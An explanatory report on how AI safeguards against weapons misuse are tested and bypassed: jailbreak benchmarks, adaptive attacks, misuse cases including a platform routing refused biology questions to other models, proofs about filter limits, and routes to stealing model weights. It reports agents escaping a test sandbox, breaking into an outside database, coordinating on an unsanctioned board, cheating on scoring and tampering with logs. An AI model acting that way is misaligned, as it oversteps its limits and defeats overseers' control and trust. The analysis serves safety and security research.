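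### The same attacks on four companies' models

Anthropic tested its own system with its own questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares companies by running the same attacks against the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The researchers, from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, ran the tests in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

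They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They tried all 1,500 on a few harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They retested the combinations that did well on larger sets of requests, and finally on all 72 in the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the 72.

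| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Although the expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, more than three quarters worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

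The results differed between domains. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten was universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3. The figure of 385 therefore shows how weak Grok's safeguards were for chemistry, explosives and hacking, but not for biology.

Other features of the test could have made the figures too low or too high. In a sample that people had also labelled, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong procedure counted as a success.

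The most important limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, because they were too expensive to test. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. Even for fixed attacks, finding no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 successful combinations out of 100 million. FAR.AI therefore presents the test as a minimum standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met it, while the other two models failed to stop attacks that competing developers already knew how to stop.

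### Attackers who adapt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a team that attacks models much as a capable adversary would. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reports that the team recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's latest when FAR.AI began testing a month later. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain. The two results are compatible because AISI's experts could change their approach whenever it failed, and getting hacking tips may be easier than getting answers to three quarters of all requests in a domain.

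AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. But it also reports that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took them 40 times as long as jailbreaking another released six months before it. According to Computer Weekly, the time required rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

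The time it takes to break a model's safeguards depends heavily on the subject and the company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers at the time, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort and money a company has put into building and testing its defences, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. If that is right, the companies at the bottom of FAR.AI's table could catch up through ordinary engineering. More of the same engineering would not necessarily make the leaders' models, which already take several hours to break, unbreakable.

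A jailbreak that takes a leading expert several hours to find is very hard for a novice to find alone. But if an expert posts one, the novice only has to copy it. Developers can change their safeguards in response, and AISI shares its findings with them for this purpose. So how long a published jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it took to find.

Automated attackers can also adapt without an expert's help. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used language models without safeguards to attack three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each a model from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. Fixed disguises almost never worked, with success rates of 0.17% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The most effective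 adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1, usually within its first few attempts.

Two kinds of attack were run in full against all three models. Pooled, they succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco concludes that robustness can fall from one version to the next. That is plausible, but the round against Fable 5.1 also used a newer attacking model, so a better attacker may account for part of the increase.

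The overall rates are a poor measure of protection against weapons misuse, because most of the requests concerned harms such as fraud, hate speech or bad medical advice, and the taxonomy has no category for biological or chemical weapons. In the cybersecurity category, the pooled attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. This fits what the head of AISI's red team said about companies concentrating their effort on a few dangerous subjects.

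The results for Opus 4.8 show how much depends on the measure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, cyber included, but one of Franco's adaptive attacks got a harmful answer to 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests. FAR.AI was looking for one method that works almost everywhere, whereas Franco's attackers could devise a new one for each request. A universal jailbreak most benefits someone who needs dozens of answers over a long project, and isn't necessary for someone who needs a single piece of malicious software.

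Franco also found that Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the pooled attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the attempts that got a reply, the most effective attack succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Much of Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came from not answering, which is an effective safeguard but makes the model less useful if it also stops people with good reasons to ask.

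### Five cases from Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes users who were trying not to be noticed, unlike testers, who attack a model and report the result. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In all five, the scientists used false locations or other means to get around Anthropic's ban on users in their regions.

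In the first case, in May 2026, the classifiers at first worked as intended and blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer saw Claude's refusals as a nuisance to his customers and had built a mechanism that sent refused questions to a competitor's model. Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model could try another, and this platform made that switch automatically.

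Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had described the task as a way of reducing excessive refusals. It also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

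In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on how a highly dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were weaker and less protected. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. "Clerical" may somewhat understate the help, which included planning studies and interpreting data as well as editing. Still, forcing someone onto a weaker model is a useful result for a safeguard, provided that no competitor offers a model as strong as Anthropic's stronger ones with fewer restrictions.

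The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The application was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two projects involved the computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, mostly presented as a search for medicines. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in his progress reports. The classifiers let nearly all of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds.

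The five cases Anthropic chose to publish are useful evidence about the safeguards, but they can't show how common such misuse is or how much of it went unnoticed. The classifiers blocked misuse when they had a clear target, and determined users responded by changing models, accounts or suppliers. But the classifiers couldn't distinguish between users seeking a medicine and users seeking a weapon when the same work could lead to either. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

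### Over-blocking and vetted access

Blocking more, as Anthropic already does with Fable, would be the obvious response to the last three cases, but it also hinders people with legitimate work to do. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions stopped researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of this burden, because most people never ask a chatbot about viruses. If, for illustration, one request in 200 is about biology and all refusals fall on those requests, a system that refuses 0.05% of its traffic refuses 10% of biology requests. Cunningham and colleagues saw a sign of this concentration in their tests, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Security specialists have the same problem because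 their work closely resembles an attacker's. Blocking more requests could make things worse if defenders lose the use of the best models while attackers get around the restrictions.

Anthropic's answer is vetted access, which already separates Mythos from Fable. People who show who they are and why they need access get a model that refuses less than the public one. In its misuse report, the company argues that a trusted-user programme is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably infer a person's intentions from a technical question.

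The argument is strong for classifiers. A developer learns more from knowing that a question comes from a vaccine laboratory than from reading the question again. Vetting also gives the developer someone to hold responsible and makes strict limits on the public model easier to justify.

But the five cases suggest that vetting would be difficult to do well. The people involved were working scientists, the bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, and at least two of the projects had state support. An identity check would have confirmed all of this. To turn them away, Anthropic would have had to judge their institutions and governments, as it already does crudely through its regional ban. If a vetting programme relies on such judgements, Anthropic will easily admit a well-known American university but struggle to assess a small laboratory in a country with few links to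 the company, even if that laboratory is the one closest to an outbreak.

Vetted accounts would also be more valuable to steal or resell than ordinary ones, because their safeguards are looser. Anthropic says that safe access will require signals about the account and the institution, and enough stored data to notice misuse. Storing that data conflicts with zero data retention, which some customers want for good reasons, such as protecting unpublished research. None of the five cases involved Mythos, so they don't show how well Anthropic's own vetting stops people from gaining access under a false identity or lending a genuine account to a colleague.

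## What reliable prevention would require

However carefully a company vets its customers, some people will keep trying to get weapons help from its models. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts is reliable against a single attempt, but the chance that at least one succeeds grows with each further attempt, whether the attempts come from one determined attacker or many casual ones.

### How many attempts a safeguard must survive

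Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a million independent attempts is about 63%. To keep that below 1%, the developer needs to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 100 million.

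A million attempts is a reasonable assumption. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. If one query in a million were an attempt to get weapons help (a guess, for illustration), OpenAI alone would have received about 730,000 attempts in a year.

It is hard to show that a safeguard meets this target. By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in m independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure probability p is below about 3/m, because a safeguard with a p of exactly 3/m would pass all m tests only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million independent tests in a row without a failure.

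| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | At least one success in a million attempts | Failure-free tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost certain | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | just under 1% | 300 million |

Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers in an estimated 1,736 hours. At that pace, 300 million attempts would take about 2.6 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,300 people, and the attempts would all have to fail. A program could make attempts much faster, but the tests are informative only if they resemble what real attackers will do. The developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its safeguards.

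### Attackers who learn from failure

FAR.AI's test shows that the meaning of a rule-of-three limit depends on how testers choose their attempts. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, and none was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the success rate below about 0.3%. They spread the draws evenly over 23 basic approaches and chose the additions to each at random, so some combinations were more likely to be drawn than others. The 0.3% is therefore a limit on the average success rate across the 23 approaches, with each approach counting equally no matter how many combinations it allows.

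Each approach got only about 43 draws. If 7% of the combinations built on one approach were universal jailbreaks, 43 draws would miss all of them about 4% of the time. An attacker who favoured that approach would need about 14 attempts on average to find one.

The grading further weakens a finding of no universal biology jailbreaks, because the automated graders missed a third of the biology answers that people had labelled as successful. If they missed answers at that rate for every technique, a jailbreak that worked on all the biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% that counted as universal. The graders cannot have missed that many throughout, since ten combinations did pass for biology on Grok 4.3. The estimate also comes from only 60 answers, all from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

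The bigger problem is the assumption that attempts are independent. It can overestimate an attacker's chance of success, because a million near-copies of a failed request add little to that chance. But it greatly underestimates an adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal and is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. A success rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore not an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve. In Franco's experiments on Fable 5, the best adaptive attack succeeded more than 100 times as often as fixed disguises.

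Attackers also copy each other's jailbreaks, so a million people making one attempt each are nothing like a million independent trials.

### What a theorem about filters proves

A mathematical proof might show that a safeguard is reliable enough when testing cannot, but so far the best-known proofs about safeguards show limits on how reliable they can be.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied prompt filters, which read a request and either reject it or pass it to the model. Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool proposed in the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that must be done one step after another, so using more computers does not help. If such puzzles exist, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model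 can catch every harmful prompt, because some harmful prompts will look exactly like innocent ones to any such filter. A model with more time to compute than its filter can work out things that the filter can't.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, but cryptographers have proposed several, based on different assumptions about which calculations are hard. This is probably the safest of the theorem's conditions. The others limit it more:

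- The filter must be much faster than the model.
- The developer may train the filter by trying prompts on the model, but the filter cannot fully inspect the model's workings while it is in use.
- The filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.
- Innocent prompts must be varied enough that the harmful ones have something to blend in with.

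Ball and colleagues show that for any model there is an altered version with this weakness, though they concede that the altered version may behave in a contrived way. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that Claude or ChatGPT has the weakness. It rules out a fast filter that a developer could attach to any model, without knowing how the model works, and be certain of the result.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that look contrived on paper have often turned up in practice. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Real AI filters also have the kind of gap that the theorem exploits. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that another team, inspired by the theory but using no real cryptography, obtained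 forbidden information from models including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because their filters could not interpret what the models could.

Quanta also overstates the theorem by presenting it as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology. There are at least two kinds of safeguard that the theorem does not rule out.

One option is a detector inside the model, such as Anthropic's probe, which is fast because it reuses what the model has already computed. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its internal signals probably reflect this. Timm and colleagues recommend such detectors for much the same reason. They also recommend monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which can reveal that a model is complying even when the answer is disguised. This doesn't prove that a probe will recognise every harmful request, but the theorem doesn't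 rule it out.

The other is a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had such a filter could use it instead of the untrusted model, and that somebody would then have to make the filter safe. This objection is strong if the worry is that the model can't be trusted, but weaker for a company that trusts its model reasonably well and mainly worries about its users. Such a company could have a second copy of the model check each exchange. This might roughly double the cost of running the service, but an attacker would have to get the answer out of one copy while deceiving the other.

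Ball and colleagues prove a related result about filters that read the answer as well as the prompt. Such a filter can fail to tell harmful answers from harmless ones even if it takes longer to run than the model. But the proof defines harm in a way that the filter has no practical way to check, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A novice needs instructions simple enough to follow, and a filter that can interpret those instructions has a fair chance of recognising a plain recipe for a weapon. The result is more worrying for answers whose danger depends on what someone does with them later.

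A second proof, by the US standards agency NIST, extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to show that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST describes the proof in *Mathematical Proof Supports a Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* and concludes that developers need to keep monitoring and updating their systems.

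Neither proof gives a value of p for any real model. The proofs rule out perfection, at least for the safeguards they cover. But a developer who needs a p of one in 100 million does not need a perfect safeguard, because a successful attack can exist and still be so hard to find that nobody finds it.

### Projects made of legitimate requests

More computing power would help with the weakness described in Ball and colleagues' theorem. It would help much less with a second obstacle, which is that a harmful project can consist entirely of individually legitimate requests.

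Suppose a weapons project needs answers to five questions that students, doctors or engineers also ask in their ordinary work. The harm lies in the combination of answers, or only in what the person intends to do with it. Even a filter as capable as the best expert in the field would have no good reason to block any of the questions if it read them one at a time.

A rough calculation shows what a developer could gain by looking at the questions together. Suppose one in a million people who ask about a subject is working on a weapon, and that person is ten times as likely as anyone else to ask each of the five questions. One question raises the odds that a user is dangerous from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, all five raise the odds to one to ten, a probability of about 9%. That is too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify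 having a person review the account.

If the same user splits the questions between two accounts or two companies, nobody sees more than three of them, and the odds never rise above one in 1,000. Even without this split, the calculation probably overstates how well monitoring works, because real questions aren't independent, and a legitimate specialist who asks one of the five is likely to ask some of the others.

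In the worst case, a legitimate project needs exactly the same answers as the harmful one. All five questions are then no more likely to come from an attacker than from a defender, so even a perfect classifier could not tell the two apart from the conversation alone. The two toxin-design projects that Anthropic disclosed in September came close to this case. A developer can tell an attacker from a defender only with information from outside the conversation, such as who the person is, where they work or what they have ordered from suppliers.

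Most tests of safeguards avoid this problem, since they need requests whose harmfulness isn't in dispute. For half of FAR.AI's requests, Timm and colleagues looked for questions that were dangerous whatever reason a user gave. They had two experts rate each question and revised any that someone could make harmless by rephrasing it. Even then, the experts in chemistry and explosives partly disagreed about how harmful some questions were, because the same materials and procedures have ordinary industrial and educational uses. If specialists with time to think disagree about questions chosen to be clear, a classifier will do worse with questions that an attacker has made ambiguous. Since the test used only requests that are harmful individually, a good score on it is very little evidence that a safeguard can stop divided projects.

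Dividing a project takes some skill. The person has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, which is much of what a novice lacks. This obstacle to prevention therefore matters most with trained people, but it will matter more with novices if they can get that knowledge from a less protected model.

### Harm that nobody asked for

In every failure described so far, a user wanted something the developer meant to withhold. In 2026, AI agents also did things their users had not asked for and did not want. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carry out a task over many steps.

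In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, it used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

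About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They spent much of the remaining time trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The user's request was legitimate, since the company was testing its own product. A filter that checked only that request would have missed the danger, which came from the methods the agents used after they had begun work.

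AISI also had a smaller incident during a routine cyber test. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some were attempts to deceive real people, but AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

OpenAI points out that AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks. The software developer Simon Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. He is right that the rate is weak evidence of how the products customers use would behave, since those run with classifiers. But agents are commonly given internet access, and the instructions had named several systems as out of scope. The models' training alone did not keep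 them within the limits of the task.

AISI later studied this behaviour in simulations where the agents could not reach real targets. It reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, both with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

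The formula for repeated attempts also applies here, with ordinary runs in place of attacks. At a rate of 6.3% per run, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 48%, and at 29.2% it is about 97%. AISI's simulations presumably made such attacks more likely than most jobs would, so these rates should not be applied to everyday use. But customers run agents far more than ten times, and a rate thousands of times lower would still produce incidents.

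According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra breaks restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model can improve on average while getting worse on one kind of violation. The kind in AISI's finding matters more for cyber weapons. OpenAI also warns in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

It is also hard to predict from one test how an agent will behave in another setting. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the environment in tests of 23 models. Six were strategic, meaning roughly that they would matter to a system weighing up whether breaking a rule was worthwhile, and six were not. The two groups contributed about equally to how often the models did something unsanctioned. If incidental details of a task matter as much as its incentives, testers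 cannot cover the dangerous cases just by thinking about where a model would have something to gain.

Rescorla recommends assuming that an agent will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A developer can restrict an agent's access to networks, passwords and tools without predicting its behaviour, but the Hugging Face incident shows that the restrictions have to be strong enough that the agent can't break them. They also make the agent less useful. No comparable restriction exists for a chatbot whose written answer includes a dangerous step the user didn't ask for, as Relman's did, because the harmful information is in the answer itself.

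### What would count as a breakthrough

Cryptographers show that a cipher is secure by showing that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, rather than by trying to break it 300 million times. The designer can also strengthen the cipher at will, because adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the work of trying every key, and the user hardly notices the difference.

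Safeguards on language models have neither property. AISI measured a 40-fold increase in the time needed for a biological jailbreak, but no developer has a setting it can turn up to gain another factor of 40. A proof would also need an exact definition of what the safeguard must prevent. Shafi Goldwasser, one of Ball's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't know what it means to align a model with human values, because they seem to be "a moving target". "Help with a biological weapon" is narrower than human values, but divided projects show that it isn't precise either.

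A full proof is therefore a lot to ask for, and a lesser advance would still be a breakthrough. The most useful would be a detector that recognised dangerous content inside the model, however the user had phrased the request. Researchers could test this without 300 million trials by freezing the detector, waiting for other people to invent new kinds of jailbreak, and checking whether these worked any better than the old ones. Today's safeguards improve mostly because developers learn from successful attacks, whereas a detector that passed this test would have held against attacks invented after it was finished. Passing still wouldn't prove a p of one in 100 million, but it would make a low p much more believable.

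Another route to reliable prevention would be a capable model that really lacked the dangerous knowledge, because attackers can't extract what isn't there, however many times they try. Filtering the training data is the nearest existing method, but users can still supply the missing facts, and it would do little about hacking.

Neither advance would solve the problem of divided projects. Solving it would require better information about users, and perhaps an arrangement for companies to compare what they see. Such an arrangement would depend more on agreements about privacy and trust than on new science.

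### Guarantees or higher costs

Many people who work on safeguards would say that all this sets the wrong standard. Locks and bank vaults don't guarantee security either, but they make theft slow, expensive and risky enough that most people don't try it and many who do are caught. Timm and colleagues compare good safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine, since each layer may fail as long as another holds. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes a similar view of agents that exceed their scope. He told Transformer that the solution lies in measurement and monitoring, transparency and "an engineering mentality".

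The arithmetic partly supports this view. Take the safeguard with a p of one in a million, which looked hopeless against a million attempts. Suppose the filter stays the same, but reviewers monitor usage and ban an attacker's account after 1,000 attempts on average. Each account then has only about a 0.1% chance of success before the ban, so the attacker will need about 1,000 accounts. At $20 each, these would cost about $20,000, and the attacker would also have to avoid being recognised with each new account.

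Someone who gets a dangerous answer also still has much to do before they have a biological weapon. If only one in 1,000 people who got the answer could use it successfully, a million attempts at that p would have about a 0.1% chance of leading to a weapon, compared with a 63% chance that somebody gets the answer. The safeguard can be much less than perfect here because the physical difficulty of the work provides most of the protection, whereas cyber attacks have no such barrier.

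Layers of defence multiply each other's effect only if their failures are independent. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 1% if they made the same mistakes. Anthropic has some evidence that its probe and its text classifier make different mistakes. But attackers will look for requests that both miss, so the combined miss rate is likely to be higher than the product of the two individual rates.

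One stronger objection is that a company can make only its own model harder to misuse, while attackers can choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, including those whose weights anyone can download. It hardly matters that Fable 5 is difficult to jailbreak if Grok 4.5 is easy to jailbreak and good enough for the purpose.

Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. He thinks guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective and at best force these users onto slightly less capable open-weight models. He would put most of the effort into physical barriers, such as restricting the materials that weapons need and watching for suspicious attempts to buy them. This is a good argument for adding those barriers but a weaker one against safeguards on models, because it concerns people with skill and money, and most of the extra danger from a chatbot may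 come from people who have neither.

Making misuse slower and more expensive is a reasonable aim against novices, and the best current safeguards may be close to achieving it when a less protected model wouldn't meet the attacker's needs. It isn't enough against an organisation that can spend millions of dollars and wait for years. It also depends on the attacker having to use the model through the company's computers. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can make a million attempts in private, paying only for chips and electricity.

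## How weights could be stolen, and the five levels of protection

A developer has to make many complete copies of a model's weights, and a thief needs only one. A popular model's weights are in use on thousands of machines around the clock, so the developer can't lock them away as it could something it rarely used.

### The weights from training to customers

During training, thousands of chips together hold the weights and adjust them at every step. Chips fail often in a system that large, so the training program regularly saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A run that lasts months leaves many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

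The finished model then goes to several groups at once. Researchers fine-tune and test it, and each variant they make can be another full set of weights. Other employees use it in their work. Customers' questions go to groups of chips, and each group holds a full copy of the weights in memory. A busy service needs many such groups, often in a cloud company's data centres. Some developers also let other organisations run the model on their own machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats training, research, internal use, the public API and other organisations' premises as five environments that each need protection.

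RAND recommends encrypting stored weights as a basic control, which protects them well unless the thief also gets the key. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because the chip does arithmetic on the actual numbers, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect them while they are in use. A commercial model also has to respond to requests from the internet, which limits how far its developer can isolate the machines that run it.

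Weights are still easier to protect in some ways than a developer's other secrets. RAND estimated in 2024 that the leading models took up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or stop someone copying them. Hardly anyone who uses the weights needs to see them directly. A researcher can fine-tune a model, for example, through software that doesn't reveal its weights. By contrast, an engineer can memorise a model's design and take it out of the building.

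Stealing a model's weights would save the thief the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model cost half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief could also pass the model on without its safeguards, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that this could happen at scale.

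### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights. Its researchers included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that are not public. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems of some kind.

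Fifteen of the routes involve ordinary computer security and make up four of the nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. Another category covers five routes specific to AI, such as training a copy on the model's answers, which doesn't require the weights file. Three routes let an outsider reach data or networks that are normally inaccessible, for example by eavesdropping.

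Of the remaining 15 routes, seven involve physical access and range from planting a device to a military takeover. Three go through the companies that provide a developer's equipment, software or services. The last five use people, by means such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

The attacker can choose among these, so a developer gains little by defending heavily against one category while neglecting another. Good passwords don't stop a bribed engineer, and a developer that also vets its engineers can still be attacked through a flaw in a supplier's software. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can let an attacker bypass the rest of the security. The weak point can also be outside the company. The intruders who broke into LastPass, a password manager, started with an employee's personal computer, where a media program still had a flaw that its maker had fixed more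 than two years earlier.

### How the experts judged feasibility

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The lowest, OC1, is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest, OC5, is a thousand specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion. RAND also scored how feasible each route to stealing weights is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

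According to RAND's announcement of the report, for example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a developer uses for machine learning, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

These figures are expert estimates, not results from attacking an AI company. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. They collected initial estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion was centred, rather than calculated averages.

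The 80% is the chance that this one route brings a state's attackers closer to the weights at an average technology company with only basic security, not the chance that they steal the weights. A theft usually takes several steps. If it took three, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the theft would succeed about half the time, and less often against a company with better security. However, the scores describe a single operation, and a state can try again.

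The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers most likely to succeed. RAND gives several reasons to think the estimates for states are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state can also develop a tool once and use it against many targets, so it can afford tools that would be too expensive for a single attack. These are good reasons, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell when an expert overestimates states.

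The scores from 2024 are also no longer a safe guide to what small groups can do. The classes describe an operation by the number of people and days it involves, but models such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can now do some of the work. One person with $1,000 can probably attempt more in a few days than the experts assumed. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

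### What each level adds

The five security levels match the five classes of attacker. SL1 should stop OC1, SL2 should stop OC2, and so on. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, basic limits on access, regular software updates |
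| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
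| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

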